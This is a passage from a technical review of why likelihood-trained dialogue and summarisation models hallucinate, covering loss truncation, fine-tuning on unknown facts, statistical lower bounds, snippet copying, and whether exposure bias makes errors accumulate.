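Kang and Hashimoto's work on summarisation comes closer to a direct test. They trained a model to write headlines for articles in Gigaword, a large news dataset, and sampled from its full distribution. Crowdworkers scored how much of the information in each headline the article contained. Human headlines averaged 3.63 and the model's 2.96, with standard errors of 0.05. A perfect learner would have matched the human score. Kang and Hashimoto chose Gigaword partly because they thought neither the size of the dataset nor the quality of standard models would limit the results. Likelihood training can evidently leave a model less faithful than its data even when decoding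 does not favour likely words. However, the model was small by later standards, and the task was not dialogue.

### Where the extra hallucination could come from

A model may be too limited to represent how people write. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the right ending is "her mind", and after "He lost it and was completely out of", it is "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A dialogue model that receives the snippet but has not learned to connect it to the question is similarly limited.

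Kang and Hashimoto fit a single bell curve to data with one main cluster and some unwanted points to its right. Maximum likelihood stretches the curve to cover both. Its peak lands between them, where there is almost no data, so even the most likely output is a poor one. By analogy, a dialogue model might blend supported and unsupported replies into statements that no person would write. This remains a conjecture for large language models, which can represent several clusters much more easily than a bell curve can.

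More training data might reduce hallucination, but there is little evidence of this in dialogue. Training T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia before FaithDial barely changed its hallucination rate, but the extra data contained many hallucinated replies, so this doesn't show what more clean data would do.

In the audit, Dziri and colleagues suggested that hallucination is easier to learn than faithful use of a snippet. The reverse seems to be true for headlines. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% required a fact missing from the supplied text. One headline, for a story about a Microsoft software release, included "Thursday" although the text did not name the day. The unsupported headlines were harder for the model to predict, with an average loss of 34.3 against 20.5 for the supported ones, and they made up over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40.

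Small talk may be easier to learn than invented facts. A model can learn to say "I love it" without reading the snippet because the phrase suits almost any topic, whereas a detail that a wizard invents, such as a hidden cove, is hard to predict. Researchers could test this by tracking the loss on small talk, invented facts and supported replies separately during training.

Pretraining on internet text may also contribute to hallucination. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, argue that an off-topic snippet, or one with irrelevant detail, can prompt a dialogue model to use facts stored during pretraining. At test time, their method runs the model a second time without the earlier conversation and subtracts a fraction of the resulting word probabilities from the original ones. They report less hallucination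 in Chinese conversations, but both runs use the same pretrained model and the same snippet, so the improvement does not show that stored facts were the cause.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that learned associations can override a prompt. They wrote biographical paragraphs that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time when they had to answer with only a name. In many of these cases, the model had correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues also set 500 everyday problems. They illustrate this kind of problem with the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking,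 presumably because people usually walk short distances, although the car has to get there too. Error rates on the 500 problems ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues support this with a theorem in which the model favors the association that was more common in pretraining. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so it describes what happens when a model ignores the evidence but doesn't explain why a model would ignore it. The questions also forced a choice between two answers, whereas a dialogue model can usually avoid such a choice by restating its snippet.

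A change of topic between training and testing can also raise the hallucination rate, since a model that matches people on familiar conversations may not match them on unfamiliar ones. This may be why T5 trained on FaithDial did worse on CMU-DoG. Topic shift is a weaker explanation for T5's hallucination rate on FaithDial itself, because the training and test conversations came from the same collection.

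### Removing the replies that are hardest to predict

Kang and Hashimoto's proposed remedy for noisy data is loss truncation, which stops training on the examples with the highest loss. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with the ordinary loss. Early losses say little about which examples are bad, and even a bad example can teach fluent writing.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the value that separates the top fraction c from the rest. Update this value every 10,000 examples.
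3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above that value, so that it no longer changes the model.

For Gigaword they set c to 0.6, which discards the 60% of examples with the highest loss. For especially reliable headlines, they also had the model write several candidates for an article and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. They call this rejection sampling. The scores for factual accuracy were as follows.

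| Source of headlines | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.63 |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, nucleus sampling (p = 0.4) | 3.42 |
| Ordinary training, sampling from the two likeliest words | 3.29 |
| Ordinary training, full sampling | 2.96 |

Truncation with rejection sampling beat every other method and scored slightly higher than people. The table does not show how much truncation contributed, because it has no row for truncation alone or for rejection sampling with ordinary training. A separate evaluation suggests that both mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, truncation alone raised the quality of sampled headlines from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered their diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding rejection sampling raised quality to 0.92 but cut diversity to 0.12.

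The mathematical case for truncation uses the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the best possible classifier could tell model replies from human ones. A small share of bad data can change this distance only slightly, whereas it can make the KL divergence infinite. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

TV² ≤ ½ KL(hₖ ‖ p) + 2c + c²

where hₖ is the distribution of the human replies that remain after truncation. Low loss on the remaining replies therefore limits the distance from all of them, including those discarded. But for c = 0.6, the last two terms add up to 1.56. TV cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty for the value they used on Gigaword, and it can only be informative when c is below about 0.41.

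The distance also doesn't favour faithfulness when most human replies are unsupported. In the example with six unsupported replies out of ten, a model that always gave supported replies would be at least 0.6 from the human distribution, while one that always gave unsupported replies could be only 0.4 away. If truncation helps with Wizard of Wikipedia, where most replies contain hallucination, it must be because of which replies have a high loss.

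Truncation could favour supported replies even when they are in the minority. Suppose the unsupported 60% is spread evenly over 60 different inventions, and the supported 40% evenly over four paraphrases of the snippet. Each invention then has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6 nats, while each paraphrase has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3 nats. Truncation would discard the inventions first, although together they outnumber the paraphrases. It would be less effective against stock remarks such as "I love it", which many people write in nearly the same words. It would also tend to discard longer replies if the loss is summed over words.

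In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues trained T5 with and without loss truncation and had people rate 200 replies from each version on the FaithDial test set.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Loss truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% hallucinated | 42.5% hallucinated |
| FaithDial | 23.2% hallucinated | 24.2% hallucinated |

The drop of 13.3 points on the noisy data is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is well short of the 32.6 points that T5 gained from the rewritten replies. Word overlap with the snippet rose from 61.7 to 65.0 out of 100, as one would expect if truncation had mainly removed replies that strayed from the snippet. The truncated model still produced some small talk, such as claiming to be a nurse who found hospital work tiring when asked about becoming a paramedic. It also responded appropriately to only 33.3% of 200 questions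 that the snippet could not answer, which is unsurprising because discarding bad replies does not add examples of admitting ignorance.

Loss truncation made no detectable difference on the clean data. It can reduce inherited hallucination by dropping the replies that teach it, but FaithDial had few such replies left. The hallucination that T5 added must have come from something other than a small group of training replies with unusually high loss.

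### Teaching a model to assert what it cannot know

Training on many unsupported replies might also teach the model a general tendency to make claims without a basis, beyond the particular claims in those replies. When a wizard names a nearby cove, for example, the model is trained to produce a detail that it could not have derived from the snippet or, presumably, from anything it learned before.

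In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea on questions that a model had to answer from memory. They used Google's PaLM 2-S language model and facts from Wikidata, such as where a town is located. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, each time taking the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

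The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that fitting a training set made entirely of unknown facts would lower accuracy by 8.3 points, while fitting one made of known facts would raise it by 7.3. The effect extended to types of question that were not in the training data, with an estimated drop of 3.0 points and gain of 3.2. They conclude that the model probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

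Two changes limited the damage. One was to stop training early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data instead of 50, which left most unknown facts unlearned. The other was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half of the facts unknown, ordinary training reduced accuracy from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end. With the replaced answers, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points, and the model answered more than half of the test questions.

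*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, reproduces the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but disputes the explanation. Accuracy on known facts held out from training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the loss to interference, in which storing a new fact damages similar facts already in the model.

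To separate interference from a habit of guessing, they invented facts about places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and places with random identifiers. Both sets should teach a habit of answering without knowledge, but the city-like names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while the random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. In another experiment, they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, but the loss in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2.

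The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to state unfamiliar facts itself makes a model unreliable. The test with random identifiers is less conclusive, because a model can easily recognise questions about random strings and could learn to guess on those without also guessing on questions about Milan.

Neither paper tested a model that was given a passage to answer from. Both count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could previously answer the question from memory. When the answer is in the passage, the model doesn't need to remember it, so damage to a stored fact should matter much less. Interference is therefore a poor explanation for most hallucination in grounded dialogue.

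The habit of making unsupported claims could carry over more directly, because training on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies rewards it on many different topics. FaithDial also includes something like the "I don't know" remedy, because its editors wrote some replies that admit ignorance. In sampled conversations with a question that the snippet could not answer, these admissions made up about a third of the wizard's replies. But the editors also removed thousands of other hallucinations, so T5's improvement after training on FaithDial does not show how much the admissions helped. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the number of unsupported replies fixed and varying the number of admissions in the training data.

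### What the statistical theory implies when the model has a passage

A different line of work argues that some hallucination follows from accurate prediction itself. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, that no rule could predict. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that it produces claims about as often as their probabilities imply. They prove a lower bound of the form

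hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small error terms

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is an old statistical estimate of how often new text will contain a fact the training text lacked. A calibrated model must reserve about that much probability for unseen claims. Almost every plausible claim about a fact such as what a stranger ate for lunch is false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

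The bound depends on technical assumptions about how the facts are distributed. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without one of them, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound is uninformative. It also derives new lower bounds to complement those of Kalai and Vempala.

Little of this applies to a model with a supplied passage. Kalai and Vempala themselves find "no clear statistical argument" that such a model must contradict or go beyond its source, since one could check each reply against the text and discard the bad ones. They note that OpenAI reported reducing this kind of hallucination more than errors of memory when it developed GPT-4. The argument may still apply to a question that the passage doesn't answer, if the model has learned to answer from memory anyway.

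Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to models that receive a prompt, and they say it covers models that search for and retrieve text. They turn any language model into a classifier by treating a reply as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Their theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (most valid replies / fewest invalid replies) − δ

The ratio compares the largest number of valid replies to any prompt with the smallest number of invalid ones, and δ measures miscalibration. If a model's probabilities misclassified 10% of replies, and the other two terms were small, at least 20% of what it generated would be wrong. (The misclassification rate refers to a half-and-half mix of valid replies and randomly chosen errors.)

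A competent reader can usually tell whether a snippet supports a reply, whereas nobody can judge a claim about a stranger's birthday without having seen the date. A good enough model could therefore bring the misclassification rate, and with it the bound, close to zero. The bound still matters for a weaker model, which will generate both supported and unsupported replies if it can't tell them apart. Telling them apart was not trivial for models of FaithDial's period, as the critic's errors show.

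The theorem is hard to apply to dialogue for two reasons. First, it assumes error-free training data. FaithDial comes close to this, but Wizard of Wikipedia does not, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to make a model err more. Second, the ratio of valid to invalid replies is much harder to estimate in an open conversation than for birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The theorem offers a plausible reason why a weak model adds hallucination when it learns from clean data, but nobody can yet use it to predict a figure like T5's 23.2%.

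### When the model copies instead

The same loss can produce the opposite failure, where the model recites the snippet. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, found that several models they trained on Wizard of Wikipedia often did this. The table shows the share of replies that copy a run of at least 16 tokens from the snippet, and the average share of each reply's tokens that also appear in the snippet.

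| Source of replies | Copied run of 16 tokens | Tokens found in the snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 6.5% | 47.8% |
| T5-base | 72.8% | 82.3% |
| T5-large | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| BART-large | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 45.5% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2% | 60.6% |

(The LLaMA figure needs caution. Yang and colleagues report copied runs of 32 tokens in 37.3% of its replies, which is impossible because every such run contains one of 16.)

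Yang and colleagues blame the likelihood objective, which they say a model can "cheat" by copying the snippet. Human replies share many words with the snippet, so its next word is often a good guess. Once a model has copied a few words, the next one becomes even more likely, and the model can go on to copy the rest of the sentence. The copied reply is faithful to the snippet but may not answer the other speaker. In the audit, the linguists judged 42.0% of CTRL's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia supported but uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies, and most of those CTRL replies copied large parts of the snippet. CTRL's designers had trained it to overlap with the snippet, but Yang and colleagues saw copying without such training.

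The likelihood objective does not fully explain this copying either. People copy a run of 16 tokens in 6.5% of their replies, and a perfect learner would do the same, but T5-base did so about eleven times as often. Some models trained on the same human replies with the same loss amplify unsupported small talk, while others amplify recitation. GPT-2 has done both. It mostly ignored the snippet in the audit, but nearly half of GPT-2 large's replies in Yang and colleagues' study copied a long stretch of the snippet. Model size may explain some of the difference, but the decoding method may explain more. The audit drew words at random, while Yang and colleagues' main experiments used beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply.

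## What is exposure bias, and do errors have to accumulate?

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model to continue text that people wrote and then having it continue its own. Errors can build up as a result, as many researchers have worried, with each bad word making another more likely. But they don't have to, and the experiments suggest that the effect is small over the length of a typical dialogue reply.

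### One error, averaged over different prefixes

Call the words written so far the prefix, c. The model's error at that point is the divergence between the human and model probabilities for the next word v:

ℓ(c) = ∑ᵥ h(v | x, c) log [h(v | x, c) / p(v | x, c)]

Maximum-likelihood training averages this error over prefixes that people wrote. If a reply has T words and cₜ is the prefix before word t, the average error per word is

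ε = (1/T) ∑ₜ E[ℓ(cₜ)], where people wrote cₜ

Multiplied by T, this is the divergence KL(h ‖ p) from the previous section, so training pushes ε down. When the model generates a reply, it extends prefixes of its own, and its total error is

R = ∑ₜ E[ℓ(cₜ)], where the model wrote cₜ

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, use these definitions to measure exposure bias. R is about Tε if the model predicts as well after its own prefixes as after human ones, and larger if it predicts worse after its own. The decoding method affects R because it determines which prefixes the model writes, but it doesn't affect ε.

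A perfect learner would have no error after any prefix that people write, and it would write only such prefixes, so R would be zero too. Exposure bias can therefore hurt only an imperfect model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) add in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that training on human prefixes does not by itself bias the objective, since the loss still measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one.

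The worry that errors accumulate came from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action in situations the expert encountered. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the actions are words. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that a small early deviation can take the learner into situations the expert never encountered, where it imitates less accurately and deviates further.

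Samy Bengio and colleagues raised the problem for text generation in 2015, when they proposed gradually replacing gold words with the model's own during training. A year later, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias as the mismatch between training and generation and suggested that it might make errors accumulate. Many later papers assumed that it does.

### What one wrong word can cost

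Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case for imitation learning in 2010. If a model makes an error with an average probability of ε per word while its prefix is still good, the chance that it has made one by word t is at most about tε. In the worst case, every word after the first error is also bad. Summing these chances over T words gives an expected number of bad words on the order of T²ε. If each error stays isolated, the expected number is only Tε.

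The table shows the difference when the chance of going wrong is 1% at each word.

| | 20-word reply | 200-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one error | 18% | 87% |
| Expected bad words if errors stay isolated | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected bad words if the first error spoils the rest | 2.0 | 114 |
| Worst-case bound, T²ε | 4 | 400 |

The first row is 1 − 0.99ᵀ. For the third row, word t is bad if the model has made an error at or before that word, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over 20 words gives 1.97. The bound is about twice as high because it doesn't account for late errors having few words left to spoil. For 200 words, the bound exceeds the length of the reply.

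Arora and colleagues apply the same bounds, Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε, to text. These are more a guide than a guarantee, because the worst case assumes that the loss on each word is at most 1, whereas the divergence ℓ has no upper limit.

The first row of the table and the 2022 audit's overall hallucination rate both count whole replies, so whether errors spread makes no difference to either. Foster and colleagues give a more general form of the bound that shows this. If the total cost of a reply is at most C, the expected excess cost is on the order of CTε. For a count of bad words, C equals T, which gives the quadratic bound. For a yes-or-no judgement of the whole reply, C is 1, so the bound is on the order of Tε.

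A model can therefore amplify hallucination even if its errors don't accumulate. In the audit, 38.0% of the human replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were faithful, compared with 18.8% of GPT-2's. If GPT-2 started from the human rate and also had about a 3.5% chance of adding an unsupported detail at each word, that would produce the whole gap in 20-word replies, even if no error led to another.

If errors did accumulate, replies would contain more unsupported content after their first error. That could help explain GPT-2's high rate of full hallucination in the audit, but the rate could also be high because GPT-2 didn't use the snippet even at the start of its replies.

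How much harm an error does also depends on whether it can be repaired. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, which is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a model wrote that surfing waves are found mainly in the Pacific, a careful person who took over could return to the snippet in the next sentence and limit the damage to one claim. A model has to do the same without having been trained on its own mistakes.

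### A failure to generalise

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that exposure bias is a separate problem. A model with enough capacity could match its training distribution perfectly while seeing only gold prefixes, and those prefixes appear in the loss only because the probability of a sentence is a product of conditional probabilities. According to Schmidt, the model fails at test time because it generalises badly to sentences it has not seen. The usual likelihood tests do not reveal this well, because a sensible new sentence and a malformed one are both missing from the test set and so lower the score equally.

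Schmidt trained small recurrent networks on 90% of a million sentences from a collection of books and tested them on the rest. An ordinary language model had an average loss of 47.65 per sentence on the training data and 53.01 on the test data. When words generated by the model replaced 1% of those in the training prefixes, the losses were 48.08 and 52.90. This second model fitted its training data less closely and did slightly better on new sentences, as one would expect from any method that reduces overfitting.

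This fits Schmidt's interpretation, but the improvement in test loss is only 0.11. The test loss also uses gold prefixes, so the experiment could not show whether the model had become better at continuing its own text.

In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to detect exposure bias by having a recurrent network complete news sentences, using openings from both its training data and unseen test sentences. The completions got worse as the openings got longer, and the decline was steeper for the unseen openings. They saw this as evidence of exposure bias. However, people had written both sets of openings, so the network was never given its own text to continue from. As He and colleagues object, the comparison measures the gap between training data and unseen data.

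### Continuing from good and bad prefixes

He et al. tested accumulation more directly by changing who wrote the prefix. They trained a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a language model designed for long contexts, on half of a large set of Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 words of some text, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that was either taken from a real article or written by the model. The model then wrote another 20 words. If errors in its own prefixes accumulated, these 20 words should have been worse than those it wrote after human prefixes, and the gap should have grown with prefix length.

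They scored the output in several ways, including BLEU, which measures overlap with short word sequences in real text. They then divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes, so a ratio above 1 means the model's prefixes did some harm.

A second experiment measured prediction error directly, which requires knowing the correct probabilities. The researchers therefore treated the 16-layer model as the source of correct text and trained a 4-layer model on samples from it. They compared the two models' probabilities for the next word using a divergence that, unlike the one above, has an upper limit. The ratio in this experiment is the smaller model's error after its own prefix divided by its error after a correct prefix. In both experiments, the researchers also tried shuffling the words of the correct prefix.

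| Measure and prefix | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, model's own prefix | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Prediction error, model's own prefix | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Prediction error, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

The models' own prefixes worsened the results by at most about 3% at any length tested, and the effect did not grow with length. Shuffled prefixes did much more damage, so the measures could detect a bad prefix. Replacing 30% of a prefix with random words lowered BLEU by around 10%. When the model kept writing after a shuffled prefix, its later text became steadily more normal, which is the opposite of accumulation. He and colleagues call this self-recovery.

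They also asked crowdworkers to rate 250 continuations in each condition on a scale from 0 to 5. Continuations of human prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the text before them. The prefixes themselves probably explain part of the consistency gap, since a prefix that makes less sense is harder to continue consistently. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

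The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless claims that teacher forcing leaves a model unable to recover from its mistakes. It does not test this claim, and He and colleagues' results are evidence against it, at least for fluency.

But fluency is a much lower standard than faithfulness. One of He and colleagues' prompts was the start of an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam. Continuing from its own prefix, the model wrote that he became chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew jets and Mitsubishi Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The continuation reads like Wikipedia, but no article supports it. Neither BLEU nor the crowdworkers' ratings checked facts, so these results show only that a model returns to plausible prose.

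He et al. also use a small example to show what it would take for a model's own prefixes to cause serious harm. In a language of two letters, people begin with A and B equally often. A model predicts the next letter perfectly after B but has an error of 0.4 after A, so its average error after human prefixes is 0.2. If the model itself begins with A 90% of the time, its average error during generation is 0.36, or 1.8 times as high.

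The harm arises because the model tends to write the prefix after which it predicts worse. He et al. consider this an unlikely result of maximum-likelihood training. If the model predicts better after B, then B probably appeared more often in the training data, so the model should also write B more often. This argument is plausible for a model that samples from its full distribution, but weaker for decoding methods that change how often the model writes each prefix.

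### Measuring the excess error

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about accumulation. Their measure, excess accumulated error, compares a model's total error over the first l words with the error it would make if its own prefixes did no harm:

excess = 100 × (R − lε) / lε

It is zero if R equals lε, and 100% if the model makes twice the error that its performance on gold prefixes implies.

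They tested the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Since nobody knows the true human probabilities, they used a second GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia articles, as the standard. The tested model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued for up to 512 tokens.

| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.7% |
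| Greedy search | 61.0% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.94 | 48.7% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 39.4% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest words | 35.4% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 24.8% |

(A figure caption in the same paper gives over 70% for greedy search.)

The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic, in line with the theory. The greedy continuations show how errors can accumulate. After a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War, GPT-2 wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then kept repeating the sentence. Each copy in the prefix presumably made another more likely.

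They also found that a model's loss on gold text is a poor indicator of error accumulation. As they included more words of each passage, the loss had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error ε but only 0.40 with the error per word during generation.

The growth may be quadratic, but it is very slow. If R had reached the worst case of T²ε after 512 tokens, the excess would have been 51,100%, but the highest value in the table is about 70%. GPT-2's errors therefore led to some further errors, but the total stayed far closer to Tε than to T²ε.

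The excess is also hard to interpret because the second model, used as the standard, was trained on Wikipedia text that GPT-2 had not trained on. A human prefix from Wikipedia gives GPT-2 continued examples of the style to follow, while its own prefix may drift towards ordinary web text, so some of the excess could come from this difference in style. The standard may also be unreliable after long stretches of repetition, since its Wikipedia training contained little such text.

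### Short replies and long documents

The two sets of results disagree less about short texts than about long ones. If the excess for full sampling reached 39.4% after 512 tokens and grew in proportion to length, it would be only about 1.5% after 20 tokens. The same calculation gives about 2.4% for greedy search. These rough extrapolations are similar to the small effects that He and colleagues measured. A dialogue reply is usually much closer to 20 tokens than to 512.

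The two studies' results do differ on how the excess grows with length. When the total excess rises in proportion to length, the excess at the most recent word rises twice as fast. Based on Arora and colleagues' figures, the gap in He and colleagues' experiment should have widened from about 3% after 20 words to about 9% after 60, but it stayed at 1% to 3%. The studies used different models and different measures of divergence, and nobody appears to have applied both tests to the same model, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

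More recent work suggests that better training can reduce exposure bias even without training a model on its own text. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 and Llama models to imitate larger ones. Each small model had to match both the larger model's output and predictions read from the larger model's intermediate layers. Dhakal and colleagues report less exposure bias than with the standard method of imitating only the output, although the training text was fixed in both cases. This result fits the view that a model's own prefixes do less harm when it has learned the task better.

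### When length matters in theory

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for models trained on the log loss, which is the loss in maximum-likelihood training. The older analysis bounds the error at a single step and then multiplies by the length. Theirs bounds the difference between whole sequences. Suppose there are N possible models, one of which matches the human distribution exactly, and the training data contains n independent replies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that maximises the likelihood satisfies

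D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between the human and model distributions over whole replies. The length T does not appear. For any score between 0 and 1 that judges a whole reply, such as whether it is faithful, the model's average can fall below the human average by at most D.

The guarantee depends on N not growing too much as replies get longer. This condition can be met if the model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. If each position has separate parameters, the dependence on length returns. Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. In simplified tests on language generation, performance was also largely independent of length, though they call those results more nuanced.

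The result changes again if we count bad words instead of judging whole replies. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the expected number of errors can still be kept proportional to length. But people vary their replies in conversation, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable unless the task satisfies a condition similar to recoverability.

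The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when none of them is, for instance because the models are too small. They construct cases in which the best available model has a squared distance of b from the target and would be nearly as good on long texts as on short ones. In these cases, training on the log loss instead selects a model whose squared distance is on the order of bT, up to a ceiling.

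The training data contains enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method whose error stays within a constant factor of the best available model's at any length, but it is impractical to compute. They also prove that no objective that sums losses on individual words, even one that trains on the learner's own prefixes, can avoid error growth in proportion to T in the worst case. For a simplified family of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can remove most of this growth, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

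These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much exposure bias will affect a particular dialogue model. But they suggest that the model's limits matter more than the use of gold prefixes. A small model that cannot represent how people use a snippet is at greater risk than a large one that can.

### The argument from (1 − e)ⁿ

A simpler argument that errors accumulate has circulated since 2023, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun used it to argue that language models are doomed on long outputs. If each token independently has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, this is 37% for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000.

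Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens are alike. They argue that correctness depends mostly on a small number of key tokens, such as those that state a fact or change the topic. If k of the n tokens are key, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest, which they expect to approach zero as the context grows. The outcome then depends on how fast k grows. If it grows with the logarithm of n, reliability declines much more slowly than in LeCun's argument. If k stops growing, reliability eventually stops declining.

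Dividing tokens into two groups does not by itself make a text more likely to be correct. If 100 tokens have an average error rate of 1% and all the risk falls on nine key tokens, each of those nine has an error rate of about 11%. The chance that the whole text is correct is then about 35%, slightly lower than if the risk were spread evenly. Any benefit has to come from the number of key tokens, k, growing more slowly than the total number, n, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but do not demonstrate. Their main evidence is an earlier finding that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a fully correct text still declines exponentially with length.

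A stronger objection is to the assumption that errors are independent. In the 20-word example where the first error spoils the rest, about 10% of all words are bad. With that error rate, the formula predicts that only 12% of replies are free of errors, but the true share is 82%. Bad words that occur together affect fewer replies than the same number scattered at random. Many replies can therefore be free of errors even when the error rate per word is high, although the replies that do have errors contain more of them.

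Arbuzov and colleagues call their paper a synthesis and present no new experiments. Their argument weakens the case that reliability must decline exponentially, but they don't show how quickly reliability falls in practice.

### When errors spread

Errors are most likely to spread when a model often writes prefixes that it continues badly. This happens in the repetition loops in Arora and colleagues' greedy output, and long outputs give such loops more time to develop. Weak models are more vulnerable because they continue more prefixes badly. A model that samples from its full distribution and writes only a sentence or two has much less opportunity to accumulate errors.

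In grounded dialogue, the snippet might help keep the model on track. It stays in the input even if the reply starts badly, so the model can still use it to choose each later word. For this reason, Schmidt expects exposure bias to matter less when a model has a source text, especially if it can attend to individual words in that text. Schmidt's experiments did not include a task with a source text, however. The snippet also can't help a model that hasn't learned to use it.

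The theory has a further limitation for studying hallucination, because it defines an error as a departure from how people write. Suppose a model given the snippet about waves begins its reply with "I absolutely love", which nothing in the snippet supports. A person who had typed those words would very likely write "surfing" next, and so would a model that imitates people perfectly from that point. The model's error ℓ is zero at every later word, even though it completes an unsupported claim and may add a story about a favourite beach.

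Unsupported content can therefore spread through a reply while R stays low. The reverse can also happen, since a model stuck repeating its snippet departs from human writing at almost every word but stays faithful to the snippet. To find out whether one hallucination leads to another, researchers have to compare the later words with the snippet as well as with what a person would have written next.

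## Does exposure bias cause hallucination within a single reply?

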